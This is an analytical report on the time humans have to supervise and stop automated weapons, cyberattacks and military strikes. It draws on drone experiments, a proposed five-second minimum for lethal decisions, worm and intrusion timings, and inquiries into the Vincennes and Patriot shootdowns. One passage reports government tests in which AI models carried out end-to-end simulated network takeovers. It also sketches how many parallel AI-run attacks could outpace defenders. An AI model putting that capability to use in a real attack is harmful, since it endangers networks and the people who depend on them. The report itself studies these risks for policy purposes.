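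The operators were thus fairly quick once they knew about a problem. The delays that reduced the margin most came between the first sign of trouble and the start of diagnosis, so measuring decision speed alone would miss them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous the vehicles are, because the person still has to keep track of events.

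### Too much trust in the machine

The most serious errors in the drone experiment came from changed orders. Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list, and the operator then had to keep the drones from attacking it. Although the order arrived as a red message with a sound, the participants destroyed eight of these targets. Seven were on the faster mission, where each person had three opportunities for this error, a rate of roughly 19 percent. One was on the slower mission, where each person had two, a rate of roughly 4 percent.

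Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, see signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's decision without looking for evidence against it. Operators under management by exception destroyed more wrong targets than those at the passive and active levels, even though they had up to 30 seconds to veto each shot and the message with the changed order was on their screen. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that these operators let the computer fire without comparing its plan with the latest orders. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable when a wrongly fired weapon would do great harm, despite its better overall performance.

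The evidence for this interpretation is weak. The differences between the levels were not statistically significant, and operators at the manual level also made more of these errors than the passive and active groups, although they had to fire every weapon themselves. Overload could explain the errors at both the manual and super active levels, where operators took longest to answer routine questions during the mission, which suggests that they had the least attention to spare. The two publications also differ about how well the super active group understood the situation. Cummings and Mitchell base their claim of good awareness on answers to questions during the mission, but according to the 2005 report, the researchers dropped that measure in favour of an observer's ratings.

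Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how often a trained crew would make the same mistake. It does suggest that a short introduction to an AI system could make overreliance worse.

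### What changes the time required

Workload affected nearly every measure in the drone experiment, and some operators handled it better than others. One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling over a target for almost five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a dangerous area. Ignoring part of the task can therefore be the better strategy, but it is troubling if the neglected drone is about to attack the wrong target.

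Long quiet periods can also make people miss events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A weapons supervisor may watch for much longer with far fewer events. The drone experiment can't show this effect, because something happened every few minutes.

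Displays can save time, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Drivers respond faster to sound and vibration, and the later driving review found take-over times about 15 percent shorter with a display projected into the driver's line of sight. In the drone experiment, though, the active level's warnings backfired. It highlighted busy periods far in advance, and operators neglected more immediate problems while trying to rearrange the whole schedule to avoid those periods. Some repeatedly asked headquarters to postpone an attack, even though approval was unlikely. Operators who relied on the timeline also tended to ignore the map, and some tried to fire at a target that the drone had not reached.

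Practice makes people respond faster to familiar events, though it probably helps less with a failure the crew has never seen. SPAR-H adjusts its error rates for training, but the published experiments include few figures for weapons crews.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group in Washington, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for human decision-making between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that must respond without delay.

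The examples of such exclusions in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* are Trophy and Iron Fist, which are active protection systems for armoured vehicles, and systems that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds. The minimum is meant for attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is less critical. Armed forces could still require a longer wait, for example where many civilians are present.

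ARI gives these reasons for choosing five seconds:

- Below about three seconds, people cannot build even minimal situation awareness.
- Their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, after which more time brings less benefit.
- In research on identifying friendly and enemy forces, position data that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

The first two figures come largely from research on driving, which ARI uses because there is little direct research on weapons. It cites the study by Lu and colleagues, but that study supports a longer minimum at least as well. Participants placed the cars more accurately after watching for 12 seconds than for 7, and their speed judgments kept improving up to 20 seconds. None of the scenes lasted five seconds. The participants also watched attentively from the start, whereas a supervisor may first have to look up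 from another task. The reviews that recommend 7 to 10 seconds for a distracted driver also support a longer minimum.

The third figure measures the effect of old position data, which mislead a soldier because the people on the map have moved. Extra time to think does not have this disadvantage if the data stay up to date. The finding is a good reason to keep refreshing the display during the five seconds, but it does not show that a ten-second wait would make decisions worse.

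ARI also cites the Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, whose operator had less than ten seconds. It argues that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, but by that reasoning five seconds would also be too short. ARI acknowledges that the case does not prove a five-second minimum would have saved the aircraft, and it describes the figure as a lower bound that would make human judgement possible without guaranteeing it. The driving data support this modest claim, since they make it plausible that one second is too little, but they don't show that five is enough.

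In the drone experiment, operators had up to 30 seconds to veto a shot, six times the proposed minimum, and still let the computer destroy targets that headquarters had withdrawn. More time helps only if the supervisor uses it to check the decision. ARI acknowledges this and calls for training and for displays that explain the machine's decisions. It also wants the Pentagon to buy only AI systems that have passed reliability tests, each with a document listing its known failures and the situations it is unsuitable for.

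The proposal sets a minimum time for each attack but no limit on how many attacks one person may supervise. If ten recommendations arrive together and their five-second periods run at the same time, the supervisor has half a second for each. Counting only the supervisor's undivided attention toward the minimum would prevent this, but it would slow the force down far more.

The exclusions could also fail when the machine misidentifies its target. In 2003, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. A rule that covers attacks on aircraft but exempts defence against missiles would have exempted that engagement, because the exemption would have depended on the same misidentification that the operator needed time to question.

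A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show trained weapons crews a mixture of correct and incorrect targets, give them 3, 5, 10 or 30 seconds to reject the incorrect ones, and vary how many targets arrive at once. They would count how many incorrect targets the crews reject and how many correct ones they reject by mistake. The results would be a much better basis for a legal minimum time than figures from driving.

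### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The latest version as of March 2026 was *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

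The 2023 text requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. This limits how long a weapon may act alone, much like the first factor in Cook's test, but the text sets no minimum time for a supervisor to make a decision.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgement has lacked a clear definition. ARI argues that an operator could satisfy it by approving a recommendation after a glance. The vagueness also has an advantage, because the suitable level of judgement differs between a system that stops a rocket in a third of a second and a drone that can circle for an hour. A single number would treat the two alike unless the law contained exceptions, which is why ARI's proposal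 needs so many.

The directive may have changed since. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. CSIS also argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects the stages of a strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would help settle when a minimum decision time begins. If only the missile counts as the weapon, that time might begin after other software has chosen the target.

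In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, give operators enough data to monitor them, and include ways to intervene or stop an attack. These requirements resemble McFarland's two, information and control. The provisions that the Arms Control Association describes set no minimum time for intervention, so a weapon could have a working stop button but leave its operator too little time to press it. The draft would also set up a record of failures and near misses, which could help offset accident inquiries' bias towards cases that went wrong.

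### The cost in tempo

The main military objection to a fixed delay is that an enemy may not adopt one. ARI concedes that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed. It replies that American forces already tolerate delays from slow links and computers, and that the Aegis air-defence system on warships and the Patriot system both leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. But a few seconds may be fewer than five, so these systems might need an exemption too.

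The effect of a delay in firing depends on the distance between the two forces. Suppose they detect each other at the same moment and both have missiles that fly at 900 m/s. One fires at once and the other waits five seconds. The first missile arrives before the second force fires only if they are less than 4.5 km apart. At 60 km, the missile takes 67 seconds to arrive, so the second force can still shoot back, but it has five seconds less to guide its own missile before it must take evasive action.

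The delay also matters when there are many targets. A system that deals with one target every 20 seconds can attack 180 an hour. Adding five seconds of review for each target reduces that to 144. If the operator can review the next target while the system is still dealing with the last one, the loss may disappear.

A five-second minimum would therefore be little disadvantage in a planned strike on a building or a slow drone attack, where people can usually take much longer anyway. It would be the greatest disadvantage in close combat and in defence against many weapons at once. Commanders would have the strongest reasons to request a waiver in those fights, where operators also have the least time to notice a mistake.

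## Timings recorded in cyber and strike operations

Computers log what happens on them, so investigators can often reconstruct a cyberattack almost to the second. Armed forces rarely publish logs of their strikes, and most of the available times come from officers, software developers or demonstrations. The evidence on cyber operations is therefore better, although most of it concerns crime rather than war.

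### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, using the traffic it sent to networks they monitored. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines, of which there were at least 75,000.

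Slammer picked internet addresses at random and sent each a single packet of 404 bytes, which was enough to infect a vulnerable machine. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, a copy would find a vulnerable one about every 14 seconds. Each newly infected machine then began searching too, so the number of infected machines should have doubled about every 10 seconds, close to the measured value.

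An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for a response from each address it tried, and its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes. The hypothetical missile crew from the theory section needs 40 seconds to intervene. In that time Code Red grew by about 1 percent, while Slammer, at the rate it spread in its first minute, grew 26-fold.

Growth slows when most addresses that a worm finds are already infected. The standard model is an S-shaped curve:

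share infected = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t½)))

Here t½ is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected, and k is the early growth rate, 0.082 per second for a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. In the model, infections rise from 10 to 90 percent of vulnerable machines in 54 seconds. The real worm followed the curve closely at first but then fell behind it because its own traffic clogged the networks. The shape of its later growth is less certain because the best record, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, has a gap starting 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the worm began to spread.

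Within an hour, many administrators had blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used, which was quick by ordinary standards. They were lucky that almost nothing else important used it, since blocking ordinary web traffic might have done more damage than the worm. The blocks relieved the congested networks but did not reduce infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast. They also pointed out that a worm that fell silent after ten minutes might have taken hours or days to discover.

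Slammer's author couldn't have stopped it either, because the worm had no channel for receiving commands. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic caused congestion that led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the worm also disrupted data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

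A researcher found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. Administrators therefore had about six months before the attack to protect their machines by installing the patch. After the worm's release, they had a few minutes at most.

### Breakout and detection times

Most intruders spread more slowly than Slammer because they choose their next steps. Security companies measure their pace by breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to another machine on it. Before breakout, disconnecting one computer may be enough to contain the attack. Afterwards, the defenders first have to find out how far the intruder has spread.

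The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to break out in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The average in 2024 was 48 minutes, so breakout time fell by about 40 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as a 65 percent increase in speed. In one intrusion, the criminals began copying data out of the network within four minutes of getting in.

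CrowdStrike sells products that it says speed up response, and it measures the attacks that its own staff and software observe. An average can also hide a wide range. The 27-second case shows that a very fast breakout is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often defenders face one.

*Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median intruder took 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages user accounts and permissions on many corporate networks. Intruders often move to a second machine before they try this, so the 3.4 hours are consistent with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes. Defenders may therefore still have a chance to prevent the worst damage after breakout.

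Defenders often miss that chance because they don't know about the intruder. In Sophos' cases, the median intrusion went undetected for three days. The median was two days for customers whose networks Sophos already monitored and five for those who called for help after an incident. Intruders began copying data about 79 hours after the attack started, and defenders detected them about two hours later.

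*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports longer times from investigations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had posed as remote IT workers. Some intruders stayed for almost 400 days by hiding in network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators could no longer tell how these intruders had got in.

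| Measure | Time | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| First access to another machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike, crime in 2025 |
| First access to an attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) | Sophos, 661 cases |
| First access to data theft | About 79 hours | Sophos, 661 cases |
| Start of the intrusion to detection | 3 days (median) | Sophos, 661 cases |
| Start of the intrusion to detection | 14 days (median), 122 days for espionage | Mandiant, 2025 |

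A company that notices an intruder after three days is too late to prevent a 29-minute breakout, but it may still have time to prevent theft or sabotage. Deciding a few minutes faster would hardly help, because most of the delay comes before anyone notices a problem, as in the drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues.

The time of day also affects how quickly people can respond. Sophos found that criminals launched 88 percent of ransomware, which encrypts data so they can demand payment, outside the victim's business hours. A company with staff on duty only during the day might therefore take most of a night to respond to an alarm.

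These datasets share a bias. A company is unlikely to hire investigators for an intrusion that its software blocked within a second, and intrusions that nobody discovers aren't counted. The medians therefore describe attacks that succeeded well enough to need investigation and were eventually discovered.

### When fast figures mislead

Mandiant also measured the time between one criminal group's first access and the handover to another group, which carries out the main attack. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group often installs the second group's software during the initial break-in, so the decision to cooperate comes earlier and the 22 seconds do not include negotiating a sale. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that investigators saw such handovers in only 9 percent of the 2025 cases.

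Companies disagree even more about how quickly attackers use newly published flaws. CrowdStrike (2026) examined attacks on flaws with published, working attack code. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the attacks it observed came within 48 hours of publication. Sophos reports a median of 296.5 days between the publication of attack code and its use.

The two figures come from different samples. Sophos could identify the flaw in only 52 cases, and more than two-thirds of these involved the same flaw in SonicWall equipment, which many organisations had not fixed. Its median therefore mostly describes how long that one flaw remained useful to attackers. CrowdStrike's figure describes the initial rush of attacks. An organisation may have only a day or two before the first attacks on a flaw, and it may still be in danger a year later if it has not fixed the flaw.

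CrowdStrike's August report used to count only intrusions in which a person typed commands, but the 2026 edition also includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). A faster pace in that edition could partly reflect the new counting method.

### Preparation before a state's cyberattack

States that want to sabotage a particular power grid or command network at a chosen moment usually need much longer to prepare than criminals do. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Attackers have to find weaknesses in a system someone else built and use them without being noticed. If they hurry, they are more likely to make mistakes or be discovered. More intense effects require deeper access,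 which takes longer to gain and is harder to hide. Attackers also can't be sure how an unfamiliar system will react, so they may lose control of the effects.

In December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Investigators concluded that the intruders had been inside the power companies' networks for six months or more. At one company, operators saw the cursor move across a screen and open the breakers but could not take back control. The companies had months to find the intruders, but the operators had almost no time to intervene once they saw the attack.

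If the defenders had found the attackers after 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, they would still have had about two months to remove them. The attackers' superiors also had six months to cancel the operation. Unlike a missile crew after launch, they could have done so just by withholding an order.

Slammer fits Maschmeyer's argument in one respect, since it was extremely fast and its author had no control over it. NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, also spread far beyond its intended victims. But such examples don't prove a general rule. A state that gains access to many networks in peacetime can later act quickly in all of them, so the slow phase may be over before a crisis begins. Leaders who learn of the access only during the crisis could not have made use of the preceding months.

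States can also gain initial access quickly. CrowdStrike reports that a group linked to Belarus was using a flaw in the Linux operating system little more than 20 hours after its disclosure. But getting into a computer is only one step towards switching off a power station, and the report does not measure how long the later steps take.

### Attacks run by AI

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether a model made by the American company Anthropic could carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end. The model had to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, becoming the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average.

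The institute soon repeated the test with a newer version of the model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

AISI separately estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. By that point AISI's longest tasks, at 12 hours, were too easy to measure the best models accurately.

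These lengths measure how long human experts would take, and a model may carry out the attack faster or slower. AISI's published results give success rates and the amount of text the models processed, but not how long the attacks took. Working from the institute's first results, the software commentator Robert Bowley estimates in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) that a human expert would complete the simulated attack faster, more cheaply and more reliably than the model. The newer version succeeded twice as often, which weakens his point about reliability.

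The simulations also lack defenders. AISI (2026) notes that they begin after the attacker has gained access to the network and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, an attack that set off alarms might end within minutes. The tests therefore can't show how much time a human defender would have.

They do support a more limited conclusion about tempo. Human attackers need sleep, and a state has only so many experts, but if one model can complete the whole chain, its owner can start many copies at once. Suppose 50 attacks start at the same time, each takes five hours, and a security team needs 30 minutes to investigate each one. The team can investigate ten in those five hours, so it would be too late for about 40, even though none of the attackers was faster than before.

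### From detection to fire

For strikes with physical weapons, the most quoted figure comes from Project Convergence, a series of US Army exercises. The Army said that at the first exercise, in the Arizona desert in 2020, it cut the time between detecting a target and sending a firing instruction from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Software searched satellite images for targets, and another program proposed a weapon for each. The figure excludes the flight time of the shell or missile. The Army chose the targets, the place and the moment, and no enemy was jamming its links or planting convincing decoys.

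In 2022 *The Times* reported that GIS Arta, a program Ukraine uses in its war with Russia to pass target locations to nearby guns, had cut the time needed to open fire from 20 minutes to about one. The Ukrainian developers had an interest in presenting their software well, and nobody published the underlying records. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported the same year that Russian artillery could fire within about three to five minutes of a drone finding a target.

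Small attack drones shorten the chain differently, because the same crew can find, follow and hit the target. A drone takes longer to arrive than a shell, but its crew can usually call off the attack during the flight. Published videos of such strikes are poor evidence of timing, because units choose successful ones to publish and often cut out the search.

At sea, defenders have less time. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the Middle East, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 about attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement on ships in the Red Sea. He said that a ballistic missile could reach a ship about 75 seconds after launch and that the ship's captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. The 9 to 15 seconds covers only the decision and is a commander's summary of his crews' experience, but it is close to the 10 seconds calculated earlier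 for a crew facing a fast sea-skimming missile.

A ship's last line of defence leaves less time for human intervention. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away with its Phalanx gun, which can detect and fire at missiles automatically. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a mile in a little over five seconds.

On 7 April 2003, during the air war over Iraq, American intelligence believed that Saddam Hussein was in a building in Baghdad. A B-1 bomber already in the air attacked it about 12 minutes after its crew received the coordinates. The crew hit the right building, but Saddam survived and the bombs killed civilians. The 12 minutes do not include the time intelligence officers spent assessing the original report, and a faster crew would not have corrected a mistake made at that stage.

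### Maven and the pace of approval

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to have software search drone video for people and vehicles. It now combines data from many sensors, proposes targets and helps staff match them to weapons. In 2024 Bloomberg quoted a targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as saying he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The officer was describing one stage of the work, so his figure is not comparable to the Army's 20 seconds from detection to firing instruction.

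American forces also used Maven in their 2026 campaign against Iran. US commanders said that they had struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. People could have had longer than that to consider each target, because many could work at once. If 100 officers had split the work evenly, each could have spent more than two hours on each of their targets. Planners had probably also prepared many of the strikes before the campaign began. The total doesn't show how many people reviewed the strikes, how long they took, or how many proposals they rejected, all of which one would need to know to judge how careful the reviews were.

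### The 20-second approvals in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried approvals comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call*. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. By this account, the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

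The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules. The army did not say in its reply how long these checks took.

*The Guardian* received the officers' testimony before publication and reported it at the same time. This gave the story a second editorial check, but both reports relied on the same witnesses. Without logs or other documents, outsiders can't tell whether 20 seconds was typical of the whole army, of one unit, or of a few weeks early in the war. The claim is plausible evidence that some officers worked this way, but weak evidence that 20 seconds was the average.

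If the account is accurate, the haste had little to do with the speed of weapons. Approving 50 targets a day at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes. At five minutes each, it would take just over four hours, which fits within a working day. According to the same investigation, the attack often came later, after another system had reported that the person had entered his home, and sometimes he had left again before the bomb fell. The army could have used that interval to check his identity and whether he was still there.

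Put side by side, the published figures cover very different parts of a strike.

| Case | Published time | What it covers | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence, 2020 | 20 seconds | Detection to firing instruction | Demonstration |
| GIS Arta, Ukraine, 2022 | About 1 minute | Preparing to open fire | Combat, press report |
| Russian artillery, 2022 | 3 to 5 minutes | Detection by drone to fire | Combat, outside analysts |
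| Red Sea, 2024 | 9 to 15 seconds | Captain's decision | Combat, commander's statement |
| B-1 over Baghdad, 2003 | About 12 minutes | Coordinates received to attack | Combat |
| Maven, 2024 | 45 seconds | Approval of one target | Officer's estimate |
| Lavender, Gaza | About 20 seconds | Approval of one target | Combat, anonymous officer |

### What happens to the time saved

A quicker chain can give people more time for review. Suppose a mobile rocket launcher stops for ten minutes and a missile needs two minutes to reach it. If the staff take seven minutes to locate it and choose a weapon, they have one minute left to check for civilians. If software does the same work in 20 seconds, they have 7 minutes and 40 seconds:

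time for review = time the target stays − preparation − flight time

Commanders can also use the saved time to process more targets. The officer who used Maven could have kept to 30 targets an hour and examined each for two minutes, while the software did most of the preparation. At 80 an hour, he has only 45 seconds for each. Which of these happens depends on orders and staffing, not the software.

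In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson expects competition to push armed forces towards speed. Restraint may seem irrational to leaders who believe that a delay could be fatal. Watson nevertheless thinks armed forces can choose their tempo, and recommends that they regulate it deliberately. Watson also argues that software influences people before they decide anything, because it determines which information they see and which targets appear urgent. A reviewer with seven extra minutes might therefore spend them looking at the same misleading picture. The argument rests on strategic theory and a hypothetical crisis in the western Pacific, without measured times.

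When a ship is defending itself, faster software may not free any time for review. If a missile is 15 seconds away, the captain can't get a second opinion even with faster software. The choice between reviewing each target more carefully and attacking more targets therefore arises mainly in planned attacks and against targets that stay in place for minutes or longer.

### Undersea and space operations

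Comparable records for undersea and space operations are scarce. Few submarines have attacked ships since 1945, and navies keep the details of their patrols secret. The best-documented case is the sinking of the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in 1982. The British submarine HMS Conqueror followed the cruiser for more than a day before attacking, while the British government decided whether to change the rules on which ships the submarine could attack. The delay came mostly from politics and communications, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a crew, or an uncrewed submarine, would fire on a ship after detecting it.

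Countries have so far used missiles to destroy only their own satellites: China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. Each country knew its satellite's orbit and could choose the day, so these operations don't show how long officers would need to identify an enemy satellite and approve an attack in a crisis. Jamming is much more common, but operators seldom publish when they noticed it or when they identified who was responsible. The 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network is better documented, but the attackers went through computers on the ground, so its timings belong with the cyber cases.

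## Accident and incident inquiries

Published timings of military strikes seldom show what people knew when they acted. Accident investigators can often establish this by comparing recorded data with what the crew remember. Their reports help distinguish a crew that had too little time from one that had enough but misread the situation.

Most of the cases below involve air-defence crews, who fire at something they believe is attacking them. Such a crew has two deadlines. It must recognise a wrong target before its missile hits, but if the threat is real, it must fire early enough to survive.

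### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

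| Time (UTC) | Distance from the ship | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 74 km | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 63 km | An operator reports a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters use |
| 06:51 | 52 km | The crew tells headquarters it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; an officer tells the captain it may be an airliner |
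| 06:52 | 37 km | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 28 km | Reports that the aircraft is descending reach the captain |
| 06:54 | 19 km | The first missile leaves the ship and hits the airliner about 15 km away |

The crew had about seven minutes, but the captain had much less. Fogarty calculated that Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible air threat 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, put the actual decision time at under a minute, because Rogers was preoccupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

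The published durations are not fully consistent. Crist gives 7 minutes and 5 seconds from detection to the decision, while in Fogarty's timeline the missile hit 7 minutes and 8 seconds after detection. That leaves 3 seconds between the decision and impact, but the airliner flew about 3.7 km between launch and impact, which takes 19 seconds at its recorded speed of 383 knots. At least one of the two figures must therefore be wrong by several seconds.

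The mistaken identity came from a reading on the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code. The operator aimed his query at the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds, because the equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically. Fogarty thought the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather. The ship's main computer recorded only the airliner's civilian code.

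The altitude reports were also wrong. The airliner climbed steadily until the missile hit it, but in the last half minute an operator reported that it was descending towards the ship. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. The smaller readouts did, but his chief adviser on air defence passed on the false report without looking at his own. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the operator was reading out the distance, which was falling, and others took it for the altitude.

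The crew had time to check the readout, which would have taken a second or two, but saw no reason to. The reviewers disagreed about how much difference the check would have made. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied only on the computer's data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude alone would probably not have settled whether the aircraft was a threat, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

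The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 33 km away, saw the same aircraft climbing. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships and the aircraft was not using its radar. Two crew members identified it as a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims and remembered telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The Sides is an imperfect comparison because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes and would have passed the frigate. Still, better communication between the ships could have given Rogers a second opinion.

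Rogers' restraint is the best evidence on whether extra time would have helped. He gained about a minute and a half by waiting while the aircraft closed from 37 km to 19 km, but during that time the false altitude reports made him more confident that he was facing an attack.

The captain of the Vincennes could not have waited much longer if the threat had been real. American intelligence believed Iran had Maverick missiles, which can hit a ship from up to 24 km, and the Vincennes' own missiles could not hit a target that was too close. After launch, the crew could in principle have made their missile miss by switching off the radar beam guiding it, but they had only about 19 seconds and no reason to doubt that they had identified the target correctly.

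The airliner's pilots had even less chance to intervene. The American ships sent five warnings on a military emergency frequency, which airliners don't normally monitor, and four on the civilian emergency frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to the civilian frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The Vincennes' crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility.

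### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also tracked an American fighter as a threat, and the fighter attacked the radar that was tracking it.

The best public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Its IFF had passed a ground check but developed a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. As the pilot began to descend, the flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile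 coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's IFF, got no answer and fired.

The investigators found that the operator had about one minute to decide. ARI's argument for a five-second minimum puts the time in this case at less than ten seconds, which may refer to a shorter part of the engagement. The investigators' figure is probably better for the whole decision, because they had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

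The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the clearest case here in which waiting might have saved lives without new equipment. But the crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited.

A rough calculation shows when such a delay is worth the risk. Suppose that waiting 20 seconds would reveal half of all friendly aircraft but raise a real missile's chance of hitting the battery by 10 percentage points. If shooting down a friendly aircraft and being hit by a missile would kill the same number of people, waiting is better whenever the chance that the object is friendly exceeds one in six. Many coalition aircraft were flying over Kuwait, while the Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation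 missiles from all over the world. The inquiry found that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry considered that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a better view of the wider operation.

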